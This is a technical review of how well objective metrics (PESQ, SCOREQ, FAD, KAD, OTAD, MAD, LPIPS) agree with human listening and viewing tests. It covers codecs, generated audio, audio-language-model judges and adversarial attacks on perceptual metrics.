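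Two listening tests from 2025 partly disagree about how badly objective metrics perform on neural codecs. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) reports MUSHRA tests on six neural codecs and vocoders, with 11 listeners for clean speech and 17 for speech with background sound. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) compares neural codecs with classical ones, which use hand-designed signal processing. Its listeners were recruited online, and their scores for individual clips correlated at 0.95 with those of experts.

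The table gives Pearson correlations, with the sign set so that higher is better. DNSMOS and NISQA predict MOS without a reference. WARP-Q, like MCD, applies time warping to cepstral coefficients. SCOREQ measures the distance between speech encoder embeddings.

| Metric | Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, clean speech | Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, with background | Lechler and colleagues, classical codecs | Lechler and colleagues, neural codecs |
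|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 0.937 | 0.869 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| PESQ | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| POLQA | | | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViSQOL (speech) | 0.850 | 0.593 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| WARP-Q | 0.847 | 0.632 | | |
| Scale-invariant SNR | 0.744 | 0.727 | | |
| DNSMOS | 0.683 | −0.073 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| NISQA | 0.563 | 0.193 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| PEAQ | 0.145 | 0.582 | | |

Lanzendörfer and Grötschla conclude that PESQ is still a good choice, while Lechler and colleagues found that PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL systematically undervalue neural codecs. Both can be right, because all six systems in the first test were neural, and a penalty on every neural codec would not change their order. In the second test, the same penalty would make a classical codec score higher than a neural one that listeners rate equally.

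PESQ's correlation is also lower within the neural group, at 0.58 against 0.886, and the penalty can't explain that. One reason may be that one vocoder in the first test, Multi-Band Diffusion, did much worse than the rest, which makes a high Pearson correlation easy to reach. NORESQA-MOS, another predictor in that test, scored this vocoder 3.09 on average and the other five between 4.41 and 4.46. NORESQA-MOS's Pearson correlation on clean speech was 0.871, but its Kendall coefficient was only 0.420.

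Neither study is conclusive. The first had few listeners, and two of the three neural codecs in the second were versions of the Webex codec from Cisco, where Lechler and colleagues work. SCOREQ did well in both studies, so the evidence for it is better than for the other metrics.

In the first test, EnCodec's own decoder, the vocoder Vocos and Multi-Band Diffusion all start from EnCodec's compressed version of the recording. Listeners clearly preferred Vocos to EnCodec's decoder on clean speech. EnCodec's decoder still scored higher on scale-invariant SNR, at 6.0 dB against 3.8 dB, because Vocos follows the original waveform less closely. Vocos scored better on both PESQ and SCOREQ.

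### One sentence, many good readings

A codec has to reproduce the recording it received, but a text-to-speech system starts from a written sentence, and the reference is one recording of one person reading it. On another day, that person might pause elsewhere, stress a different word or end with a falling pitch instead of a rising one. Synthetic speech that differs from the reference in these ways may sound just as good and still get a bad score, which is called the one-to-many problem.

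Aligning two clips with dynamic time warping removes differences in tempo but not in intonation, so metrics that measure intonation are still affected. PESQ gives a near-minimum score when a clip's speed changes by 5%, which suggests it would also give a low score to a second reading of the same sentence, since two readings can easily differ in length by more than that.

Choosing systems by their distance from a single reference reading also favours flat speech, just as squared pixel error favours blur. If speakers end a sentence at 100 Hz half the time and at 200 Hz the other half, a system that always ends at 150 Hz has half the expected squared pitch error of one that varies as people do, even though no speaker ends at 150 Hz.

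Listeners can also care about qualities that a comparison with the reference leaves out. Hines and colleagues describe a test in which 30 people rated calls with small changes in delay. The ratings depended mainly on how pleasant each talker's voice was. A metric that compares each clip with a recording of the same talker can't detect how pleasant the voice is, and a perfect one would have given every talker the top score.

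An evaluator can record several readings and keep the smallest distance, but this multiplies the recording work and still covers only a few of the good readings. The evaluator can also compare aspects separately, using a speech recogniser to check the words and an encoder trained to identify speakers to check the voice. Neither check shows whether the intonation suits the sentence.

NORESQA-MOS does not need a reference recording of the same words, but on speech with background sound its scores correlated only weakly with listeners' ratings (Pearson correlation 0.124).

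### Distances between audio embeddings

SCOREQ uses a speech encoder trained first to predict hidden stretches of sound in unlabelled recordings, then on people's quality ratings, so that clips of similar quality get similar embeddings whatever the words. In principle, this should let it tolerate a reading that differs from the reference. The codec tests don't show whether it does, because a codec's output keeps the timing and intonation of its reference.

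Biswas and Villemoes (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*, compared clips without aligning them. They turned each clip into a sequence of embeddings, one for each short stretch of sound, and treated the sequence as a set. They computed the Fréchet distance between the output's set and the reference's, the same calculation used in the Fréchet Audio Distance. They checked these distances against an earlier MUSHRA test with 66 listeners and 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixtures of the two.

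| Encoder | What it learned from | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, music version | Sound and text descriptions | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| OpenL3, music version | Sound and matching video | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DACe, a neural codec | Reconstructing sound | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| CLAP, original version | Sound and text, less data | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| EnCodec | Reconstructing music | 0.38 | 0.66 |

MMD did worse than the Fréchet distance with nearly every encoder. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of distance, as it did for sets of images. Even two encoders called CLAP differed by 0.31 in Pearson correlation, so a paper that reports a "CLAP distance" needs to name the version.

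The excerpts in this test came from classical codecs, so it doesn't show how these distances treat invented detail. Ignoring order is also a limitation, because swapping two halves of a sentence would change the mean and covariance of the embeddings only slightly, although the result might be nonsense.

### Audio language models as judges

An audio language model takes sound and text as input and answers in text, so an evaluator can play it two clips and ask how they compare. *AudioJudge* (2025) distinguishes scoring one clip, comparing a clip with a reference, and choosing between two candidates. Its experiments focus on comparing two clips directly, which gave more reliable results than scoring each clip alone. Most of the evidence on using these models as judges is about which of two clips is better, and little of it is about which is closer to a reference.

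*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compared five such judges with 15 listeners, who gave 449 answers on 60 pairs of clips. For each pair, listeners chose the clip with better overall naturalness and speech quality or called a tie. The judges consistently preferred speech with richer content, while listeners' choices were close to chance. This preference remained after averaging over both orders of the clips. Three of the five judges also significantly favoured happy speech over neutral speech, while listeners were more divided. With only seven or eight answers per pair, the listeners' preferences are measured imprecisely, but a consistent preference that people don't share is a problem when the task is to judge sound.

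A judge may also ignore the sound and rely on the words. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested Gemini, GPT and open models on items that keep the transcript fixed and change only the emotion, the intonation or the moment at which the emotion shifts, so a judge can't get them right from the words alone. They asked the models both to choose between two responses and to match responses to contrasting clips. Matching scores often overstated how reliably the models chose between two responses. Judges with similar overall accuracy also failed for different reasons, as some had trouble hearing the cue and others had trouble working out which response suited it.

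Agreement figures for these judges depend heavily on how researchers measure human agreement. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a speech judge on a small set of human preferences, uses panels of three people and reports how often a randomly drawn panel member matches the majority. When a panel splits two to one, this figure is 66.7%, but two different members match only 33.3% of the time, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The paper therefore calls its figure a reference, not a ceiling. Comparing each person with the majority of the other two doesn't fix the problem, because removing one of the two majority voters leaves a tie.

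## Comparing a set of generated audio clips with a reference set

When a model generates a song or a dog bark from a text prompt, there is no original recording to compare it with, so evaluators compare a set of generated clips with a reference set, as they do with generated faces. The usual metric is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which applies the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) formula to embeddings from an audio encoder.

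### How FAD works

Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, proposed the metric for music enhancement, which means making a poor recording, such as a concert filmed on a phone, sound like a studio recording. They had noticed that existing metrics penalised any departure from the studio original, even when the result sounded better. FAD compares the enhanced clips with a large library of clean music instead:

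1. Cut every clip in both collections into one-second windows, with a new window starting every half second.
2. Run each window through VGGish, a network that sorts the sound of YouTube videos into more than 3,000 categories. Keep the 128 numbers just before its final layer as the embedding.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of each collection's embeddings, and take the Fréchet distance between them.

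Each window counts as one point, so a five-second clip contributes nine. Even so, Kilgour and colleagues found the score unstable with 100 five-second clips and usable from about 300, or 25 minutes of sound. They considered 5,000 clips ideal. FAD also has FID's sample-size bias. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) showed that this bias differs between generators and between encoders. They corrected it as FID∞ does, by extrapolating to an infinite sample.

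Because the windows last one second, FAD does not measure structure that lasts longer. If someone cut every song into ten-second blocks and shuffled them, nearly all the windows would stay the same and the score would hardly change, although the verses and choruses would be in the wrong places.

### The first listening test

Kilgour and colleagues tested FAD on real music that they had damaged with noise, pops, echoes, filters, and changes of speed and pitch. The score was 0.2 for undamaged clips and generally rose with the amount of damage. Twenty raters compared pairs of versions of the same five-second clip and said which sounded more like a studio recording. Each of the 300 clips had a clean original and 21 versions with different kinds or strengths of damage, which gave 231 pairs per clip and 69,300 comparisons in total.

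FAD's correlation with the resulting human scores was 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, which is related to the signal-to-noise ratio, and −0.01 for subtracting spectrograms. FAD's advantage over the signal-to-distortion ratio is uncertain, because with 21 points the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.78. FAD also overstated the harm done by filters. Raters much preferred clips without the frequencies above 1,500 Hz to clips with only four bits per sample, but the filtered clips had the worse FAD, 2.39 against 1.63.

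None of these clips came from a generative model, so the test doesn't show how FAD responds to wrong notes, slurred lyrics or a melody that wanders. Researchers adopted FAD for generated audio anyway. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that it has been the default automatic metric for most of the period since 2023, although it correlates only weakly with people's preferences in music.

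Later tests on generated audio found that VGGish was a large part of the problem. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared FAD with listeners' ratings of generated sound effects. Spearman's correlation was below 0.1 when FAD used VGGish and above 0.5 when it used one version of PANNs, a family of networks that label everyday sounds. For music, Gui and colleagues had ten listeners rate 300 ten-second excerpts, half from three generators and half from two collections of real recordings. They computed FAD for each excerpt and correlated it with the ratings within each source. VGGish did poorly for both recording quality and musical quality, while two versions of CLAP did best.

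Practice has changed slowly. *AudioGAR* (2026) still reports FAD with VGGish embeddings, alongside a version with PANNs embeddings that it calls FD. *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) uses the name FAD for a distance between CLAP embeddings. FAD scores from different papers may therefore be distances in different embedding spaces, which are not comparable.

### What each encoder leaves out

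Any set comparison that uses an encoder can miss changes that barely move the encoder's embeddings, which are called its invariance set. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (Jeong, 2026) gives a simple bound for FAD. Suppose a change, such as added hiss, moves no clip's embedding by more than η. If each altered clip is matched with its original, the mean squared distance between matched embeddings is at most η². The Fréchet distance never exceeds the smallest mean squared distance that any matching can achieve, so the FAD between the original and altered sets is also at most η², no matter how bad the hiss sounds.

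Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, mapped these sets for six encoders. The material was 2,620 recordings of people reading aloud and 2,000 five-second clips of everyday sounds. Jeong altered every clip in the same way, then computed FAD between the altered set and the clean one. The alterations fall into four groups:

- Mild changes that a good metric should tolerate, namely a pitch shift of one or two semitones or a tempo change of 10%.
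- Damage, namely noise, missing high frequencies or echo.
- Changes to the apparent source of the sound, such as a pitch shift of four or eight semitones.
- Changes of order, namely playing the clip backwards or shuffling pieces of it that last between a tenth of a second and a second.

The raw scores are on very different scales. Under the heaviest noise, FAD reached 148.8 with EnCodec, the neural codec, and barely 1.0 with CLAP. Jeong therefore rescaled each encoder's scores by its own largest score:

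S = log(1 + FAD) / log(1 + largest FAD for that encoder)

A FAD of 10 becomes 0.48 if the encoder's largest score is 149, and a FAD of 0.3 becomes 0.38 if the largest is 1. In the table, higher values mean more tolerance in the first column of figures and a stronger response in the others.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Tolerance of mild changes | Response to damage | Response to a changed source | Response to a changed order |
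|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Reconstruct hidden parts of a sound | 0.645 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | Compress sound | 0.851 | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Learn from unlabelled speech | 0.767 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.170 |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.140 |
| CLAP | Match sounds with text | 0.694 | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.889 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.495 |

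Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, responds most to changes in order and least to damage. This fits its training, because it must transcribe words in the right order even in a noisy room. EnCodec barely responds to order. Jeong averaged each clip's embeddings over time, and shuffling the clip leaves that average unchanged if each embedding describes only the sound around it.

VGGish is the most sensitive to mild changes. When Jeong raised the pitch by one semitone, the rescaled score was 0.36 for VGGish and 0.04 for Whisper. Training a generator to lower a VGGish-based FAD could therefore discourage variation that listeners accept.

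Each score is rescaled relative to the encoder's own strongest response, so Whisper's low figure for damage means only that noise moves its embeddings much less than shuffling does. The factor of nine also applies to the rescaled scores, not to raw FAD. Jeong reports a correlation of −0.67 between the last two columns, which would suggest that encoders that respond more to the source of a sound respond less to order. However, this result depends on Whisper, and the correlation among the other five encoders is about −0.03.

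The study had no listeners, so Jeong assumed in advance which changes people would accept. This is reasonable for a whole clip that moves up one semitone, but it is untested. The results show what each encoder responds to, not whether its responses match human judgement. EnCodec responds strongly to noise, yet distances between its embeddings agreed poorly with listeners in the codec test by Biswas and Villemoes. Embeddings from the Descript Audio Codec, which sounded better than EnCodec in a separate listening test, agreed with listeners much better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.67 or 0.68 depending on the version.

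### KAD and the width of its kernel

Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025), in *KAD*, proposed the Kernel Audio Distance as a replacement for FAD. It is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of audio embeddings, with a Gaussian kernel. They say that KAD stabilizes with fewer clips than FAD, takes less computation and agrees better with human judgement. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) repeats the claim about human judgement as an established result.

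The first two advantages follow largely from the mathematics of MMD, but the third has not held up well. In Biswas and Villemoes's test of codecs at 8 to 24 kilobits per second, MMD agreed with listeners less well than the Fréchet distance for nearly every encoder. With the music version of CLAP, for example, MMD's Pearson correlation with listeners' scores was 0.76, against 0.85 for the Fréchet distance. MMD did better with EnCodec (0.41 against 0.38) and, once they left out the listening test's low-pass anchors, with one version of OpenL3 (0.79 against 0.65). They chose clips that have an original because an embedding that cannot track quality even then is unlikely to do so without one.

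Biswas and Villemoes suspect that estimates of means and covariances are more stable, while MMD is sensitive to the width of its kernel, the distance up to which two embeddings count as similar. They tried fixed widths from 1 to 10,000 on their own codec's embeddings, and none worked as well as the median distance between embeddings, about 73.

"The median distance" is ambiguous because it can be computed from the reference set, the generated set or both together. In a paper on optimal transport, Jeong first used both sets, then found that the software accompanying KAD uses only the generated set. Switching to that rule substantially raised KAD's agreement with listeners for one encoder. *SsgCaps* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a reference set for generated sound scenes, instead takes the median within the reference set.

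The rule for setting the kernel width can decide which generator scores better. Suppose one number describes each clip, and the real clips have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Generator W is too varied, with a standard deviation of 2, and generator N is too uniform, with 0.5. If the width is set from the reference set, the squared MMD is 0.094 for W and 0.064 for N, so N looks better. If it is set from each generated set, the scores swap and W looks better, because widely scattered clips produce a wider kernel, which reduces the effect of their scatter on the score. A KAD score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports both the rule and the encoder.

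### Optimal transport and the DCASE ratings

Jeong's own proposal, the Optimal Transport Audio Distance (OTAD), changes two things about FAD. The first is to replace the comparison of means and covariances with optimal transport, which matches the clips of one set with those of the other so that the average difference between matched clips is as small as possible, and uses that average as the distance between the sets. Jeong computes it with the Sinkhorn method, a fast approximation in which a clip can be partly matched with several others. APEX, the image metric, does something similar along one random direction at a time.

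Switching from FAD to optimal transport matters most when a few clips share the same serious fault. Suppose again that one number describes each clip, with real clips at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 1% of the generated clips contain an identical loud click that puts them at 10, the Fréchet distance is 0.18 and the optimal transport cost is 0.54. If only 0.1% contain it, the Fréchet distance falls about 70-fold to 0.002, while the transport cost falls about 12-fold to 0.044. Jeong proves more generally that FAD shrinks with the square of the share of faulty clips, while the transport cost shrinks in proportion to it. In a test that replaced 5% of 2,000 clips with one repeated outlier, optimal transport was 1.9 to 3.6 times as sensitive as FAD, depending on the encoder.

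The other change is an adapter, a small network that adjusts the encoder's embeddings before the comparison. Jeong trained one for each encoder on about 37,000 everyday sounds. Training pulled together the embeddings of clips that should count as alike and pushed away those of clips with noise, scrambled order or the wrong kind of source.

OTAD can also flag suspicious clips, because it gives every generated clip a matching cost. When 5% of a set was noise or silence, those clips always had higher matching costs than the good ones. When the bad clips were instead real recordings of the wrong kind of sound, a random bad clip had a higher cost than a random good one 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoder.

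A high score means that a clip is unusual, not necessarily that it is bad. Gui and colleagues computed FAD separately for each excerpt in MusicCaps, a collection of short music clips from YouTube. With VGGish embeddings and the whole collection as the reference, four of the five highest scores were for bagpipe music. A related network recognises bagpipes better than any of the other 526 sound categories it was trained on, so bagpipe clips may have unusually distinctive embeddings.

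To compare OTAD with human judgement, Jeong used ratings from the 2023 DCASE Challenge, an annual competition in analysing and generating everyday sounds. Listeners had rated nine generators on seven kinds of sound effect, such as footsteps, rain and gunshots. Each metric compared 100 generated clips with 100 real ones for every combination of generator and sound. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the ratings of audio quality for two versions of PANNs, CNN14 and Wavegram-Logmel. Most earlier FAD studies used CNN14, and Chung and colleagues got their best results with Wavegram-Logmel.

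| PANNs version | What the correlation covers | FAD | KAD | Optimal transport alone | OTAD with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | 9 generators | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wavegram-Logmel | 9 generators | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CNN14 | 63 combinations | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Wavegram-Logmel | 63 combinations | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

KAD's correlation with human judgement at generator level rises from 0.48 to 0.73 when only the version of PANNs changes, while FAD's stays at 0.80. KAD's correlation is lower than FAD's in every row, even with the encoder and kernel width that favour KAD. Jeong is promoting a rival metric, but also checked the KAD code against the official software and got matching results. The claim that KAD agrees with human judgement better than FAD does therefore holds at most for particular settings.

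The evidence for OTAD is weaker than it appears from the table. With nine generators, a correlation of 0.80 has a confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.95, so a lead of 0.02 or 0.05 means little. The 63 combinations come from the same nine generators, so they are not independent, and they mix sounds whose distances may have different baselines. The adapter helped CNN14 on the 63 combinations but made no difference to Wavegram-Logmel. With EnCodec, no metric got above 0.07, and Jeong takes this as a sign that no distance can recover what an encoder has discarded. Jeong tested only sound effects, not music or speech.

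### MAD and the MusicPrefs data

For music, the main alternative to FAD is the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) introduced. MAD takes embeddings from MERT, an encoder trained on unlabelled music, and compares them using MAUVE, a method developed to evaluate generated text. MAUVE clusters the embeddings, calculates the share of each set that falls into each cluster, and measures how much these shares differ between the sets. If a cluster holds 20% of the real songs and none of the generated ones, the score gets worse even if the overall means and covariances match.

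Huang and colleagues chose this combination after testing many encoders and distances on music that they had made worse in known steps. Each test had 11 sets of 5,000 clips, from best to worst:

- For fidelity, they added more and more noise.
- For musicality, they altered the timing and pitch of notes in digital scores and rendered the result as clean audio.
- For context, they let a generator look back over a shorter and shorter stretch of what it had already produced.
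- For diversity, they generated all the clips from fewer and fewer prompts.

A metric scored well if it put the 11 sets in the right order. Averaged over the four tests, Kendall's coefficient was 0.84 for MAD and 0.49 for FAD with VGGish, which means MAD ordered about 92% of the pairs of sets correctly and FAD about 75%. Much of the gap comes from the encoder. When Huang and colleagues averaged over six encoders, each in its best configuration, the Fréchet distance reached 0.72, MMD 0.68 and MAUVE 0.78. Recall, the share of real examples that resemble something in the generated set, scored highest at 0.84, and precision was among the lowest at 0.29. All the distances could detect noise, but most had trouble detecting wrong notes.

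These tests also guided the design of MAD, so its 0.84 partly reflects that design process. Huang and colleagues therefore collected MusicPrefs, a set of human choices between the outputs of seven openly available music generators. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk heard two clips made from the same prompt, without seeing the prompt, and said which had better fidelity and which was more musical, or declared a tie. The set contains 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each pair of generators. The table shows each generator's strength according to these choices and its distance from a reference set under each metric, with ranks in brackets.

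| Generator | People's choices (higher is better) | FAD, VGGish | FAD, CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 24.24 (1) | 5.649 (4) | 3.904 (2) | 2.744 (2) |
| MusicGen Medium | 17.28 (2) | 5.802 (5) | 3.940 (5) | 3.504 (3) |
| MusicGen Small | 14.11 (3) | 6.032 (6) | 3.987 (6) | 3.928 (4) |
| MusicLDM | 12.17 (4) | 5.538 (1) | 3.916 (4) | 4.713 (5) |
| Stable Audio Open | 11.41 (5) | 5.547 (2) | 3.883 (1) | 1.970 (1) |
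| AudioLDM 2 | 10.83 (6) | 5.632 (3) | 3.913 (3) | 5.321 (6) |
| Riffusion v1 | 9.97 (7) | 7.994 (7) | 4.179 (7) | 5.477 (7) |

Kendall's coefficient is 0.62 for MAD and 0.14 for both versions of FAD. MAD's ranking differs from people's only in placing Stable Audio Open first instead of fifth. But the coefficients are based on only 21 pairs of generators, of which MAD ordered 17 as people did and FAD 12. Huang and colleagues call MAD's correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three of the seven generators are different sizes of one model, and all three metrics ranked those in the same order as people did.

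Most of the FAD scores are close together. With CLAP embeddings, six of the seven generators score between 3.88 and 3.99. Lerch and colleagues warn that people may not be able to perceive even a statistically significant difference in an unbounded score like this.

Human judgements are also noisy. Huang and colleagues had two more people judge 126 of the pairs, and the three judges reached a majority on 88% of the musicality questions and 76% of the fidelity questions. If a majority means that at least two of the three gave the same answer, counting a tie as an answer, three people answering at random would reach one about 80% of the time. Much of this noise averages out in the overall ranking, which has 120 pairs of clips for each pair of generators, but a metric that disagrees with a single choice in MusicPrefs may not be wrong.

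### Choosing the reference set

A small distance from a reference set indicates good quality only if the reference clips are good themselves. For music, the usual reference set has been MusicCaps, whose clips come with expert descriptions. Gui and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the clips by the recording quality mentioned in these descriptions. It labelled 39% as low quality, 2% as medium and 1% as high, and the descriptions of the other 58% did not mention recording quality. Some of the clips were music tutorials. Listeners also gave lower scores for sound to the clips labelled low quality, which supports the labels.

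Gui and colleagues proposed two alternatives to MusicCaps as the reference set. FMA-Pop contains 4,230 popular songs in many genres from a free online archive, and MusCC contains 289 professionally mixed songs. Two versions of CLAP did worse at measuring recording quality with MusicCaps as the reference than with either alternative. However, MusCC consists mostly of Western pop and rock. Measured with one version of CLAP, the five MusicCaps excerpts closest to MusCC were all pop or rock, while the five closest to FMA-Pop included jazz and Latin music. A generator that produces good jazz could therefore score worse against MusCC because of its genre alone.

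Swapping one good reference set for another seems to matter much less. When Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with 7,846 licensed songs in place of FMA-Pop, the Fréchet distance's average moved only from 0.72 to 0.71, while MAUVE improved from 0.78 to 0.86. The overall pattern stayed the same. For sound effects, Tailleur and colleagues (2026) replaced 24 privately owned sounds in the reference set of the 2024 DCASE Challenge so that they could publish the set. The FAD and KAD scores of 18 generators hardly changed.

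Differences between music collections can hide the quality an evaluator wants to measure. Grachten (2024), in *Measuring Audio Prompt Adherence with Distribution-based Embedding Distances*, examined whether FAD and MMD reflect how well an accompaniment fits the music it accompanies. The test used recordings with a separate track for each instrument. Matching pairs took both parts from the same moment of the same song, while mismatched pairs combined parts at random. The distances separated matching from mismatched pairs when the reference set came from the same music collection as the pairs, but not when it came from another. Differences in style and production between collections had presumably outweighed the difference in fit, and Grachten had to design a new measure to detect fit.

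Generated clips can also sound better than the reference set. In the listening test by Gui and colleagues, clips from the commercial generator Mubert had a higher median rating for sound quality than the real songs from FMA-Pop. FAD measures distance in any direction, so it increases when clips are cleaner than the reference as well as when they are noisier.

This may explain part of the disagreement between measures that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found when they compared five music generators in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*. They scored the outputs with a program that predicts people's ratings, and measured the distance from MusicCaps with MAD and KAD. JASCO had the highest predicted ratings for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality, but MusicGen Large was closest to MusicCaps by MAD. YuE, which sings lyrics, came second to JASCO on all three ratings but was far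 from MusicCaps by both distances.

The predictor rated the MusicCaps recordings below four of the five generators for enjoyment, giving them a mean score of 6.21 with a standard deviation of 1.41. Applying the Fréchet formula to the enjoyment scores alone shows how this affects the distance.

| Generator | Mean enjoyment | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance from MusicCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASCO | 7.33 | 0.60 | 1.91 |
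| YuE | 7.08 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| DiffRhythm | 6.81 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| MusicGen Large | 6.77 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| Stable Audio Open | 4.55 | 0.56 | 3.48 |

JASCO would rank fourth of the five even with an encoder that measured enjoyment perfectly, because its clips are both more enjoyable and more uniform than the reference clips.

Nobody listened to the new clips, so the study is weaker evidence about human judgement than its title suggests. The predictor learned from earlier ratings by 158 people, and when Zhang and colleagues checked it against MusicPrefs, it matched at most 62.3% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The generators also differed in their inputs and clip lengths. JASCO received chords and drum tracks, YuE and DiffRhythm received lyrics, and the clips lasted from 10 seconds for JASCO to 95 seconds for DiffRhythm. Some of the distance from the ten-second MusicCaps clips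 may come from these differences rather than from the quality of the music.

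## What happens when a metric is attacked or optimised

Researchers usually test how well a metric agrees with human judgement on ordinary outputs, such as compressed photographs or samples from a generator. The results can be misleading for outputs chosen for their scores, whether by an attacker or by a training algorithm that optimises the metric.

The weakness comes from how unevenly a neural network responds to its input. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, studied the LPIPS distance between an image x and the same image with a small change v, which is approximately

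d(x, x + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv

H is the matrix of the distance's second derivatives at v = 0. For changes of equal size, the distance depends only on their direction, meaning the pattern of change across all the pixels. Compared with its rise in an average direction, LPIPS rose 4,540 times as much in the most sensitive direction and about 0.000006 times as much in the least sensitive one, which the team had to measure on smaller images. The Jacobian Lens Distance is designed to be more sensitive to some directions than others, and Saini and colleagues calculate that at least 89% of pixel directions leave its lens term unchanged to first order.

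Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS in two ways, using 30 photographs. They first changed each photograph towards an unrelated picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the results looked very different from the originals, and their pixel error was about 16 times that of the noisy copy. They then kept the pixel change small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The changed photographs still looked nearly the same as the originals, but the LPIPS distance between them was on average 3.1 times the distance between two different photographs.

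### Small changes that reverse a metric's choice

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how often a tiny change can reverse which of two candidates a metric scores as closer to the reference. They used the 12,227 BAPPS questions on which all five people had chosen the same candidate, so the right answer was clear. For each question, they altered the candidate that the metric had scored as closer until the metric scored it as farther than the other one.

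The study tested three kinds of change to the images. The first adjusts all pixels in one step, by at most about 6 levels out of 255. The second adjusts them in up to 30 smaller steps, by at most about 4 levels in total. The third changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's scores, not its internal workings. The table gives the share of each metric's choices that each kind of change reversed, counting only questions where the metric had agreed with people. WaDIQaM is a network trained on people's quality ratings.

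| Metric | Agreed with people at first | Reversed by one step | Reversed by many steps | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Every metric was susceptible, and agreeing better with people did not make a metric more resistant. The two versions of LPIPS agree with people far more often than pixel error does, yet the many-step changes reversed their judgements more than three times as often. DISTS agreed well with people and was also resistant, except to single-pixel changes.

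Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were invisible and did not ask people to vote again. Their judgement is plausible for the many-step changes, which altered the pixels by a root mean square of only 1.3 levels for LPIPS with AlexNet. It is less convincing for the last column, because one very bright or dark pixel can show up as a speck in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. Larger images were harder to attack in most cases. On images of 256 by 256 pixels from another collection, the many-step changes reversed 4% of choices for DISTS and 6% for pixel error, but still 73% for LPIPS with AlexNet.

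An attacker may not have access to the metric, so Ghildyal and Liu also made altered images using only LPIPS with AlexNet and tried them on 18 other metrics. They warped each image slightly, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them, and kept 2,726 images that still looked unchanged. The warp alone reversed 2% to 31% of correct choices, depending on the metric. Adding 20 rounds of small colour changes raised this to between 10% (CW-SSIM) and 43% (LPIPS with VGG), but also made the alterations larger.

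These experiments used only images. DPAM, CDPAM and the embedding distances for sound also rely on neural networks with their own invariance sets, so they probably have similar weaknesses.

### Defences and what they cost

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which transforms both images in the same random way before computing LPIPS, and averages the result over many random draws. The transformations include small shifts, flips, shrinking, swapped colour channels and changes of brightness. They help because a pattern of pixels that fools the network in one position or size often fails in another. E-LPIPS also compares every layer of the network, including the input colours. With E-LPIPS, the pixel error in their first attack fell from 16 to 3 times the limit. In the second, the distance between near-identical images fell from 3.1 to 0.63 times the distance between different photographs.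 E-LPIPS agreed with people about as often as ordinary LPIPS did, matching 69.2% of choices on BAPPS, compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for the two ordinary versions tested.

Ghildyal and Liu's warp reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's choices, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG, although they made the warped images without using either metric. Some of the E-LPIPS reversals may be noise, since its score is an average over random draws.

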